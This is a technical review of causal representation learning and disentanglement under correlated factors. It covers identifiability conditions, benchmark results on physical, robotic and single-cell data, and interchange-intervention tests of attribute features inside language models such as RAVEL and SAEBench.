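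The causal view solves one problem by defining success for correlated factors in a way that does not depend on the correlation. Finding latents that meet this definition is a separate problem. The near-perfect models of 2021 learned from pairs that a simulator produced by changing one factor and keeping all the others fixed.

### Where the pairs come from

We can't get such pairs for foot size and height by photographing a child twice, a year apart, because both will have changed. We could instead pair people of equal height whose feet differ, but someone would have to measure them first, and their faces and clothes would also differ. Successive video frames are a more natural source of pairs for something like a robot arm, where several factors often stay the same from one frame to the next. Träuble and colleagues also acknowledge that intervening on attributes such as sex or race may be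 impossible in applications concerned with fairness.

Using labels has a similar drawback. The neural network that separated colour from the other factors used 1,000 labelled images from a distribution without the correlation. In the two-printer workshop, doing the same would mean labelling as many round blue objects as round red ones, although the workshop makes 410 red ones for every 90 blue.

If two factors never vary separately, ordinary data cannot be used to tell them apart. If a workshop makes only round red objects and cubic blue ones, no two photographs of its objects differ in colour alone, and labels for shape are also labels for colour. Wang and Jordan, in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, similarly conclude that if a feature that determines a classifier's label always appears together with one that merely accompanies it, no method can be expected to distinguish the two.

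In practice, the evidence from rarer combinations decreases gradually as the correlation strengthens. The two printers make 18% of their objects in the rarer combinations of shape and colour. If each printer made its usual shape and its usual colour with probability 0.999 each, only one object in 500 would be round and blue or cubic and red. The correlations in the 2021 study were similarly severe. At σ = 0.2, the rarest combination is about four millionths as common as one that fits the correlation exactly.

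The causal view at least lets us identify which data would help. If the manager of the workshop with no round blue objects orders everything to be round, the printer that used to make blue cubes will start making round blue objects. A few hundred photographs of them would help more than any number from the ordinary workshop.

### Independent support instead of independent distributions

Wang and Jordan try to avoid interventions by asking what Suter and colleagues' definition implies for ordinary data. In that definition, factors may share confounders but do not cause one another. So if every value of the confounders allows every value of every factor, the support, which is the set of factor combinations that can occur, includes all combinations.

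The workshop with two printers meets this condition. Each printer sometimes makes both shapes and both colours, and shape and colour are independent within each printer's output, so all four combinations occur. In the combined output, shape and colour are dependent, but they have independent support because knowing the shape never rules out a colour.

Wang and Jordan propose requiring the latents to have independent support. They scale each latent to run from 0 to 1, form the box of all combinations of latent values, and find the point in the box that is farthest from its nearest combination in the data. Their score is that distance, which is zero when the support is independent, however unevenly the data fill the box. They tested whether the score could distinguish the true factors from polynomial mixtures of them on four datasets in which the factors had correlations above 0.8. It did so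 correctly in 89% to nearly 100% of cases. Total correlation, the quantity that FactorVAE penalises, was correct in 86% of cases on the robot dataset but in only 7% to 16% on the other three.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a matching theorem that requires no interventions. It assumes that the mixing function is an invertible polynomial of the kind described in the previous section, and that the factors have bounded ranges and pairwise independent support. Under these assumptions, a polynomial autoencoder recovers the factors up to order, scale and shift if it reconstructs perfectly and its latents also have pairwise independent support.

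With two factors, such as elongation and hue, each between 0 and 1, the possible values fill a square. Reconstruction already makes the latents linear in the factors, and a linear map turns the square into a parallelogram. The latents have independent support only if that parallelogram is a rectangle with its sides along the axes. Each side corresponds to changing one factor, so each factor then changes only one latent. Latents equal to the sum and difference of the factors don't have independent support, because the difference must be 0 when the sum is 0 but can be anything from −1 to 1 when the sum is 1.

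In simulations, Ahuja and colleagues obtained a mean correlation coefficient of 0.91 to 0.99 when the factors were independent and uniform, and 0.59 to 0.73 when they followed causal models that violated the support condition. They also report high scores for factors that were uniform but correlated.

### Where the support condition fails

The theorem needs bounded factors, as the similar result for soft interventions did, so it does not cover Gaussian foot length and height.

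It also needs the restriction on the mixing. Wang and Jordan's more general theorem is false as stated. It claims that any two continuous representations that carry the same information and have independent, bounded support must agree up to order and elementwise transformation. One counterexample rotates the points inside a circle within the square of possible values, by 45 degrees near the centre and by less farther out, down to zero at the circle itself. This map is continuous and invertible, and the resulting latents still fill the square, but inside the circle each latent depends on both factors. The published argument uses only the end points of each latent's range, which the rotation does not change.

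Binary factors are also a problem. Let z₁ be 1 for round objects and 0 for cubes, and let z₂ be 1 for the common combinations (round red and cubic blue) and 0 for the others. All four pairs of latent values occur, so the latents have independent support. They are even statistically independent, since z₂ = 1 for 82% of round objects and 82% of cubes. But changing only the shape or only the colour changes z₂.

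When a combination is missing, the condition can rule out the correct latents. Suppose printer 1 makes both shapes but only in red, and printer 0 makes both colours but only cubes. No round blue object appears, so the correct latents have dependent support even though shape and colour do not affect each other. With continuous factors, a method may find mixed latents that meet the condition when the correct ones do not. If elongation runs from 0 to 1 and hue never exceeds elongation, the pairs fill a triangle. Replacing hue with the ratio of hue to elongation stretches the triangle into a square, so training a flexible encoder to meet the condition could favour the ratio over hue.

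Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) separately arrived at the same condition in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, by relaxing the assumption that factors are independent. In their example, a collection of animal pictures mostly shows cows on grass and camels on sand, so a cow on sand is unlikely but possible. They require independent support only for pairs of latents, because no dataset of realistic size contains every combination of many factors. They add the distance for each pair to the training objective. The table shows the effect on Shapes3D as the median DCI score, multiplied by 100, on test images whose factors are uncorrelated.

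| Training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with the support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One correlated pair | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Three correlated pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor correlated with all the others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The penalty raises the score in every row, but correlation still lowers it considerably. The penalty helps nearly as much without any correlation (20.5 points) as in the last row (25.5), so part of the gain must come from something other than countering correlation. On the robot dataset, with one factor correlated with all the others, the penalty raised the score only from 11.8 to 16.1.

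The programs estimate the support from small batches of images, so rare combinations are a problem again. A batch of 64 photographs from the two printers will almost always include a round blue object. If the printers kept to their favourites with probability 0.999, about 94% of batches would include none, and the penalty would push the latents to fill a corner that only looks empty. Roth and colleagues do not claim that independent support determines the factors. Like earlier unsupervised methods, theirs also relies on the inductive biases of the encoder and generator networks.

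### Naming the confounder

Ordinary photographs reveal more if somebody knows what caused the correlation. If each photograph in the workshop carried the name of the printer, we could look at one printer at a time and find shape and colour independent. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *C-Disentanglement*, build a method on this idea. The user supplies a label c that stands for the confounder, and the effect of an intervention follows from

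P(g₂ | do(g₁ = a)) = Σ P(g₂ | g₁ = a, c) · P(c),

where the sum runs over the values of c. For the workshop, this gives the correct probability of 0.5 for red under an order for round objects. The formula holds if the label captures every confounder and does not include anything that the factors themselves affect.

Their autoencoder replaces the single Gaussian prior with one Gaussian for each value of the label. Each Gaussian has its own mean, and its latents are independent with variance 1. Because the means differ, the latents can be correlated overall, so if the label captures all the confounding, a disentangled model no longer has to fit worse than an entangled one.

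This still does not single out the disentangled model. Suppose that elongation and hue each average 1 for objects from printer 1 and −1 for objects from printer 0, and that within each printer the two factors are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the averages to (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), and within each printer the rotated latents are still independent Gaussians with variance 1. They therefore satisfy the new prior as well as the true factors do. Liu and colleagues argue that knowing the whole confounder identifies the factors, but they do not prove it, and it is false for groups that differ only in their averages.

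The method nonetheless scored well on several metrics. On CANDLE, it scored 0.35 on unconfoundedness and 0.54 on counterfactual generativeness, against 0.20 and 0.32 for the best competitor. On Shapes3D, where colour and shape were correlated in half of the training images, its IRS was 0.89, the same as FactorVAE's, which uses no labels.

The label is hard to choose. For a dataset of celebrity faces, Liu and colleagues used the presence of eyeglasses. Age makes people more likely to wear glasses, so this label is probably an effect of a factor rather than a common cause. Grouping images by an effect can create dependence where there was none, as with the light meter that gave one point for round objects and one for red ones. The label must also have a limited number of categories, and we can't tell from the images whether it captures all the confounding. In their fruit example, the type of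 fruit explains part of the correlation between colour, shape and size, and the place where it grew explains some of the rest.

### A definition without causes

Almudévar and Ortega deal with correlated factors in a different way, using only information theory. They call a latent minimal for a factor if, once we know the factor, the photograph tells us nothing more about the latent. They call it sufficient if it contains everything that the photograph reveals about the factor. A disentangled representation has a latent for each factor that is both. The scores are

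minimality = I(z; gᵢ)/I(z; x),  sufficiency = I(z; gᵢ)/I(gᵢ; x).

A perfect shape latent in the two-printer workshop scores 1 on both. It carries some information about colour only because shape does, which the definition allows. So here too, correlation does not count against a correct latent, and we don't need to know what caused the correlation.

The definition also detects when a latent responds to glare or shadows, even if nobody has labelled them, because minimality drops. The latent that separates red objects from the rest has an IRS of 1 but low sufficiency. With six equally common colours, it contains 0.65 of the 2.58 bits needed to specify the colour, so its sufficiency is 0.25.

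The two approaches score a latent differently when it stores the wrong but correlated factor. Suppose a latent equals 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and we score it as a latent for shape. In the workshop with two printers, its minimality and sufficiency are both 0.32, because colour provides 0.32 bits of information about shape, and colour and shape each have one bit in total. Its IRS for shape is 0, because holding shape fixed does not limit how much the latent can change. If the printers produce their favourites with probability 0.999, both information scores rise to 0.98, but the IRS remains 0.

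Almudévar and Ortega consider such a rise desirable. In their example, a latent for the shape of a fruit that also encodes its colour still carries mostly information about shape, since a yellow fruit is much more likely to be banana-shaped than strawberry-shaped. That view is reasonable for someone who will only see fruit from the same source. In the workshop with the stricter printers, the colour latent could be used to identify the shape correctly 99.8% of the time. But if the manager orders everything to be round, using it this way will misidentify half of the objects as cubes, and only the causal score indicates this risk.

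If the workshop makes only round red objects and cubic blue ones, the colour latent is perfectly minimal and sufficient for shape. It still correctly fails the causal definition, because changing an object's shape alone would not change the latent. However, no calculation from the existing photographs can show this failure, and the estimated IRS for shape would also be 1. Someone has to carry out the intervention to discover it.

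### Which changes count as separate

On real data, as the resistor example showed, someone also has to decide which variables to list as factors. For human bodies, it is not obvious that foot length and height belong on the list. Better childhood nutrition makes people larger all over, whereas leg-lengthening surgery makes them taller without changing their feet. A nutrition researcher could reasonably treat overall size as a factor, and would then count the size latent as a success.

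Träuble and colleagues point out that people can easily imagine foot length and height varying independently. But people can just as easily imagine someone growing larger with the same proportions. To choose between the two lists of factors, we need to know what somebody can actually change.

Wang and Jordan's example of dependent support raises the same question. Rabbits do not swim in the sea, so photographs never show a rabbit against open water, and Wang and Jordan conclude that "is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" are entangled features. This is right for a wildlife photographer, because choosing the animal restricts the possible backgrounds. But someone with image-editing software can put a rabbit on any background, so for that person the two are separate factors, even if both people start from the same photographs.

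## Trials on physical and biological data

Researchers usually test their methods on data they generated themselves, often with a program that satisfies the method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, argue that such tests support the theory but give little evidence of how a method would perform on other data. With real data, the true factors are usually unknown, so researchers can't check the latents against them. Gamella et al. therefore used a physical apparatus with known settings, simple enough that any general-purpose method ought to work on it.

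### The light tunnel

The apparatus is a long chamber with a lamp at one end. A computer sets the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs (g₁, g₂ and g₃). The light passes through two polarisers, which are filters that transmit light vibrating in one direction. Motors turn the polarisers to the angles g₄ and g₅. A camera photographs the result. Other sensors measure the lamp's current, the light at three positions and, with some noise, the two angles.

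The mixing function follows simple physics. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness settings until the camera is overexposed. The polarisers multiply the light's intensity by about cos²(g₄ − g₅), so they transmit the most light when parallel and very little at 90 degrees, where they also distort the colours. A small neural network can closely reproduce the photographs.

Unlike most rendered images, the photographs are noisy. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add noise, and the polariser angles change the strength of the flicker relative to the sensor noise. As a result, the same settings give slightly different photographs each time, and the variation is not just random noise added to a clean image.

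The tunnel tests only assumptions about the mixing function. The computer draws the five settings from a causal model that the researchers wrote, so red affects green in software and not in the apparatus. The tunnel therefore doesn't test whether real variables follow such causal models. Gamella and colleagues also stress that only a failure is informative, because a method that works in the tunnel could still fail on a more complicated system.

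### Three methods

Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families, partly based on whether working code was available. They ran each method on the real data and on a noise-free simulation with the same settings.

The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which assumes linear Gaussian factors, used 10,000 ordinary photographs and, for each of the five factors, another 10,000 taken under an intervention on that factor. CITRIS, a 2022 method for sequences, learned from 80,000 consecutive time steps and a record of which factor, if any, the computer had intervened on at each step. It assigns groups of latents to factors. A small network then predicts each factor from each group, and the R² should be near 1 for the matching factor and near 0 for the others.

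| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation coefficient | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for matching factors | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for another factor | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulated images. Its learned graph is always given the true number of arrows, which nobody would know in practice, so every missing arrow comes with a false one. Two errors therefore correspond to one misplaced or reversed arrow, and 7.6 errors to nearly four. The correlation of 0.891 is harder to interpret, because an encoder that recovered the three colours perfectly but returned the sum and difference of the two angles would score (3 + 2 × 0.71)/5 = 0.88, if the angles were uncorrelated and equally variable.

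CITRIS failed on both versions. It had high scores for the wrong factors, and correlation between factors cannot explain this because the final evaluation used settings drawn independently of one another.

The 2024 multiview method compares different kinds of observation of the same event. It should recover the factors two views share and discard the rest. The camera depends on all five factors, the lamp current and the first two light sensors depend only on the colours, and each angle sensor depends on one angle. The table shows R² for each factor, taken from the paper's search over training settings, at the main experiment's learning rate and batch size. Bold marks the factors the method should recover.

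| Views | Red | Green | Blue | First angle | Second angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and light sensors | **0.81** | **0.70** | **0.88** | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Camera and first angle sensor | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | **0.38** | 0.10 |
| Camera and second angle sensor | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 | **0.38** |

The method recovered the colours reasonably well. The score of 0.64 for the second angle does not necessarily mean that the latents contain that angle, because it is correlated with the colours in these data. Yao and colleagues cite the tunnel study in their criticism of R².

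The failure is clearer for the angles. Each score is an average over the encoders for the two views, and the angle sensor's reading is almost a linear function of the angle. If the sensor's encoder had passed the reading on, the average would have been about 0.5 or more even with a useless camera encoder. A likely explanation is that training rewards the two encoders for agreeing, so if the camera encoder never learns to extract the angle, training doesn't reward the sensor encoder for keeping it.

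### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A method can fail on these data because of misspecification, meaning that its theorem's assumptions are false, or because of an optimisation failure, meaning that training did not find the model the theorem describes. More training or better code may fix an optimisation failure, but under misspecification even a perfect fit can give the wrong latents.

Simulated data help to show why a method fails. Formulas for the sensors and a neural network trained on 108,900 real photographs replace the tunnel, while the settings stay the same. If a method works on the simulated data but fails on the real data, something about the real mixing function probably causes the failure. If it fails on both, noise cannot be the main cause.

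By this reasoning, the contrastive method's problem lies in the mixing function. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise, since its code assumes that the factors determine the image exactly. They suggest that noise makes the interventions hard to detect. If so, the problem is partly a shortage of data, a third possible cause that the comparison doesn't isolate. The simulator also smooths away fine detail along with the noise, so adding artificial noise to the simulated images in small steps would show more directly how much the noise matters.

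The other two methods did little or no better on the simulated data, which Gamella and colleagues see as a problem of reproducibility. They suspect that the multiview method's camera encoder misses the angles' faint effect on the image. For CITRIS, they think one of its many components may have failed and caused the whole method to fail, but they could not find out which. Changing the prior, fixing the assignment of latents to factors and doubling the training made no difference.

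Another possible explanation is that the photographs don't determine the angles, but the evidence is against it. The dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, so cos²(g₄ − g₅) is the same for 10 and 40 degrees as for 20 and 50. However, the polarisers' frames also reflect some light, and Gamella and colleagues state that different settings always give different images. To check this, they trained a small network with labels, and it predicted the settings with an R² of 0.976 on the data for the first two methods and 0.914 on the data for CITRIS. The multiview method's camera encoder, when trained with labels, reached 0.993 for the angles.

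So the real photographs contain the information, and the encoder can extract it. This is better evidence of failed training than the simulated data provide, because the simulator blurs the reflections from the frames and may remove some of the information that distinguishes the angles.

Simple tuning does not seem to fix the methods' poor results. In a search over 54 settings, the contrastive method's average score on the tunnel data never exceeded 0.36. The search found little sensitivity to these settings, although Gamella and colleagues, who ran it, attribute the methods' fragility partly to them. Choices outside the search may matter more. For instance, the contrastive method failed whenever the noise terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean.

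No later paper seems to have reported better recovery of the tunnel's five inputs. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset for a different task, predicting a light sensor's reading from the colour settings while the polariser angles are hidden. The newer *CausalVerse* benchmark returns to simulated data.

### Recovering a group of joints

One response to such failures is to pursue a weaker goal. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) try to recover the set of factors that the interventions affect, which they call the active block, without separating the factors inside it.

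Suppose that interventions change an object's elongation (g₁) and hue (g₂), sometimes both at once, but never the camera height (g₃). If neither changed mechanism involves the camera height, the g₃ component of the gradient of the log-ratio of two datasets' densities is zero. The method trains an encoder so that the gradients are zero for all but two of its latents. If the interventions differ enough for the gradients to point in every direction within the plane of g₁ and g₂, those two latents are an invertible function of elongation and hue and contain no information about the camera height. The interventions can be soft, and their targets can be unknown. However, the active factors, here elongation and hue, must include all of their own causes. If the camera height affected the hue, it would appear in the log-ratio too.

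The experiments use a simulated robot arm with six joints, seen by two cameras, and the factors are the joint angles. The first experiment applies the older score-based method of Varıcı and colleagues to data that meet the method's assumptions, with a pair of perfect interventions on each joint, and does not rely on the new theorem. The baseline is RoboPEPP, which learns joint angles from labelled images. The table converts the paper's squared errors into typical errors in degrees.

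| Training | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 | Joint 5 | Joint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions, no labels | 16.5 | 7.0 | 26.7 | 10.7 | 25.5 | 16.2 |
| RoboPEPP, 1% of labels | 21.1 | 11.3 | 27.9 | 13.2 | 28.8 | 25.6 |
| RoboPEPP, 5% of labels | 15.7 | 7.5 | 21.0 | 8.9 | 22.4 | 16.3 |
| RoboPEPP, all labels | 3.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

Acartürk and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of RoboPEPP with 5% of the labels, or about 6,500 poses. Their method trains without labels, but its latents have no units, so they used 1,000 labelled samples after training to find each latent's scale and offset. RoboPEPP with 1% of the labels, or about 1,300 poses, is therefore a fairer comparison, and their method does better than it on every joint.

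This result is much better than any from the light tunnel, although the images are simulated and free of sensor noise. It is still too coarse for most robotics. With an arm stretched out one metre from the first joint, an error of 16.5 degrees in that joint's angle shifts the hand's estimated position by about 29 centimetres. The intervention data may also be hard to collect. Somebody has to draw each joint's angle from a chosen distribution, and a person with that much control over a robot will usually know the angles already.

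The second experiment applies the block method to videos of the moving arm. In each of the six datasets, one joint moves the most, but the others also move slightly, and consecutive frames are strongly correlated, so the theorem does not apply. The encoder has up to 32 latents, and a penalty pushes the information about the joints into six of them. The table shows how much of the variation in the joint angles a regression could predict from the latents.

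| Latents | Weight of penalty | R² from the six chosen latents | R² from all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The penalty clearly concentrates the information but somewhat reduces the total. But each joint is the main target of one dataset, so the active block contains all six factors, leaving no unaffected factors to separate from it. With exactly six latents, any invertible encoder would satisfy the definition of success. The experiment therefore tests whether the penalty can gather information into chosen latents, not whether the method can separate affected factors from unaffected ones. It also used a single random seed.

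The result also does not establish that a block is enough for practical use. The regression that reads the joint angles from the block needs labelled examples and leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. Nobody used the block to control the arm. The block might reduce the number of labels a later program needs, which would be worth testing.

### What a gene perturbation changes

Cell biology suits these methods because experimenters routinely intervene on cells. In Perturb-seq, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter a chosen gene and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* distinguishes between knockouts (which delete or disrupt a gene), knockdowns (which reduce its expression), and activation (which increases its expression).

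If the factor is the gene's activity, a knockout looks like a do-intervention, because it sets that activity to zero whatever the gene's regulators do. A knockdown is a soft intervention, since the regulators still have some influence, and activation is probably soft too. But the factors in causal representation learning are usually hidden processes that affect many genes, such as a programme for cell growth. Deleting one gene from such a programme may weaken the programme, or alter its response to other programmes, without setting it to any particular value. If the gene takes part in several programmes, the knockout changes them all. For these factors, even a knockout is likely to be a soft intervention, possibly with several targets.

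Another difficulty is that the experiment often records the activity of the altered gene, and this reading may change because of the edit itself rather than a change in a programme. The mixing function would then differ between datasets, which the theorems don't allow. Leaving that gene out of the observations would avoid the problem.

Squires and colleagues tried their linear method on a dataset of 90,000 lung cancer cells. The experimenters had made the cells overproduce 83 mutated versions of one cancer gene, KRAS. The theory applies only if each mutation changed the mechanism of just one hidden factor. Squires and colleagues provide a statistical test for this kind of assumption, which checks whether data from an intervention differ from ordinary data in the way that changing a single equation would produce.

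The true factors in these cells are unknown, so the researchers made a semi-synthetic test. They fitted their model to ten high-impact mutations and 100 genes, set its smallest coefficients to zero and treated the result as the true model. They then generated new data from this model and recovered it. This shows that the algorithm can work with coefficients of a realistic size, but the new data satisfy the assumptions by construction. The test also used between 1 million and 100 million samples, whereas the real dataset has about 1,100 cells per version of the gene if they are evenly divided.

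Later work has moved away from full recovery. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) argues that most identifiability results need an intervention on every factor, which real cell experiments rarely provide. It instead tries to separate the factors that respond to perturbations from the larger part of the cell's state that does not, a goal similar to recovering an active block.

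### Judging success without the true factors

Single-cell studies mostly judge a representation by its predictions. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) tests its model on combinations of perturbations absent from training. The model predicts about as well as the one it builds on and also links its latents to known biological processes. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports that a model of how cells change over time generalises better to unseen perturbations. The paper lists the assumptions behind its proof of recovery as a limitation.

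Good predictions help biologists choose the next experiment, but they are weak evidence of disentanglement because a model can correctly predict the effect of combined interventions while its latents still mix the factors, as Yi and colleagues showed. Links to known processes make a latent easier to interpret, but a latent linked to one process can still respond to others. A more direct test would be to perturb a gene that was not used in training, and that biologists believe acts on a single process, and check whether only the matching latent changes.

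A better check is possible when people can observe the variable of interest. Yao and colleagues used ISTAnt, a set of videos of ants in groups of three, some of which experimenters had randomly exposed to a pathogen. The aim is to use a program that detects grooming in each frame to find out whether exposure changes how often the ants groom.

A highly accurate program can still give a wrong estimate of the effect of exposure. Suppose that ants groom in 30% of frames whether exposed or not, and that the program's only mistake is to report grooming in 10% of the frames where an exposed ant isn't grooming. If half the frames show exposed ants, the program is right 96.5% of the time. But it finds grooming in 37% of frames for exposed ants and 30% for the others, an effect of seven percentage points that doesn't exist.

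Yao and colleagues' T-MEX can detect this, because the program's output still depends on exposure once we know what the ants were doing. They trained 2,400 models and compared the ones that were more than 80% accurate. Those that passed the test gave significantly less biased estimates of the effect (p = 0.0047). The test requires frames in which a person has labelled the behaviour, and nobody can label a cell's hidden programmes by looking at them.

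## Intervention tests inside language models

A researcher can read and overwrite every number inside a trained language model, which makes it easier to experiment on than a cell. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token and passes it to the next layer. When the text mentions Paris, the hidden states must contain some information about the city, since the model can go on to name its country, continent or language. Researchers can then test whether it is possible to change the country in the hidden state without changing the language.

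In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this question into a benchmark covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. The experiments used Llama2-7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. They included only entities and prompts on which the model did well (it was right 97.1% of the time for cities), because the aim was to explain how the model succeeds.

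### Swapping one attribute

The test uses an interchange intervention, which copies part of a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose somebody claims that part of the hidden state, feature F, encodes the country.

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the hidden state for "Tokyo" at a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and pause at the same layer.
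3. In the hidden state for "Paris", replace F with the value saved from Tokyo and keep everything else.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. If F encodes the country, the model should now answer "Japan".
5. Do the same with "People in Paris speak". If F encodes nothing but the country, the answer should still be "French".

F can be a set of individual numbers (neurons), but it is often a set of directions. As a toy example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 1) for Paris and (0, 2) for Tokyo, and the country is encoded along the diagonal. Paris splits into (2, 2) along the diagonal and (1, −1) across it, and Tokyo into (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Replacing Paris's diagonal part with Tokyo's gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). Both neurons have changed, although only the diagonal part came from Tokyo.

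Copying F's value from a real run guarantees that the model can produce that value, whereas choosing an arbitrary number does not. Combining the copied value with the rest of another run can still create a state that no text would produce. Besserve and colleagues similarly combined a koala with a teddy bear in an image generator.

### Cause, Isolation and Disentangle

Huang and colleagues score a feature for an attribute A on two counts:

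- Cause is the share of prompts about A for which the swap changes the answer to the other entity's value.
- Isolation is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the answer stays correct for the original entity, averaged over the other attributes.

The Disentangle score is (Cause + Isolation)/2.

This made-up example has three attributes and 100 prompts about each. The two cities in every pair differ in all three attributes, and the model answers every prompt correctly without intervention. The table shows scores for three candidates for the country feature.

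| Feature | Country switches | Continent stays | Language stays | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An imperfect country feature | 80 | 60 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| An empty feature | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The whole hidden state | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The empty feature contains no directions, so the swap copies nothing, and it still gets 0.5. A Disentangle score therefore means little until we compare it with that floor. (Multiplying the two scores instead of averaging them would give the empty feature 0.)

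On real data the floor can be higher. If the two cities are Paris and Rome, the answer "Europe" counts as a successful transfer of the continent even though the answer hasn't changed.

### The results of 2024

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding F on two tests. One test used entities absent from the training data, and the other used new prompts about entities in that data. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five kinds of entity.

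| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | The whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Directions of greatest variance, selected by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned latents, selected by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions from which a classifier can read the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
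| Neuron mask | Neurons chosen by training on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | The same, trained for Isolation too | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Directions learned by training on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, trained for Isolation too | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The first four rows score no better, or barely better, than an empty feature. For the language of unseen cities, the sparse autoencoder had an Isolation of 92% and a Cause of only 5%, so its language feature was nearly empty in practice.

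Training for Isolation made a large difference to DAS. On the country feature for unseen cities, DAS scored 84% on Cause and 30% on Isolation, while the multi-task version, which was also trained for Isolation, scored 66% and 83%. But on unseen verbs, multi-task DAS, the best method overall, averaged 90% on Isolation and 9% on Cause, so its interventions mostly left the verbs' attributes unchanged.

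Isolation also varied by layer. For the multi-task country feature, it rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, which suggests that the model separates a city's attributes gradually.

### Sparse autoencoders in SAEBench

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few latents out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders and evaluated them on eight metrics, including RAVEL. Their RAVEL test used cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each.

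The procedure encodes the hidden states for Paris and Tokyo, copies selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and decodes the result back into the model. In 2024, a classifier selected the latents. SAEBench instead trains a mask on 7,000 examples, half for Cause and half for Isolation, and tests it on another 3,000. Because the mask can pick any set of latents, a good score shows that some group of latents controls the country, but not that a single latent does.

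To estimate what score is achievable, Karvonen and colleagues trained DAS-style directions and a mask together and reached 0.87. Among autoencoders with the usual 40 to 200 active latents, the Matryoshka design, which learns concepts at several levels of detail at once, scored best. Scores tended to be higher still with more than 400 active latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that having fewer active latents forces several concepts into the same one.

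Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the metrics five times on one widely used autoencoder for the model Gemma-2 2B. The Disentangle score averaged 0.706 and varied little between runs, so a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is reliable. For Cause, which averaged 0.676, the difference would have to be 0.075. When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, each trained from three random seeds, a different one scored highest on Cause for each seed. Chanin also checked other metrics against artificial hidden states with known features, but could not check RAVEL this way because it needs a real language model to answer the prompts.

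### Why country scored lowest

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares five methods in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the test prompts are about the attribute that the swap should change and half are about another attribute, so the percentage of correct answers works much like the Disentangle score.

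*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) adds a random subspace and a new method, PSI, to the same comparison. The researcher states which answers are possible and how a swap should change them, and PSI takes its training targets from the model's own probabilities, so it needs no list of correct answers. The table shows each method's score at its best layer, in percent.

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
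|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole hidden state | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Mask on neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask on principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask on sparse autoencoder latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| PSI | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |

DAS scores highest in every column, and sparse autoencoder latents do no better overall than plain neurons. Muratore and Mathis attribute PSI's lower scores to its training targets. For continents, the model's most probable answer was correct on only 43.8% of prompts.

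Mueller and colleagues report that all five of their methods did worst on country, which they suggest may be harder to disentangle. This holds for DAS on both models, but there are exceptions, such as the whole hidden state and the neuron mask on Gemma.

The random-subspace scores provide a simpler explanation for part of this. A swap that changes nothing is still correct on the half of the prompts where the answer should not change, and on the other half whenever the two cities share the value. If the probability of sharing is p, the score is 0.5 + 0.5p. The random-subspace scores then imply that about 24% of pairs share a continent, 10% to 14% a language and 2% a country, so country has a lower baseline.

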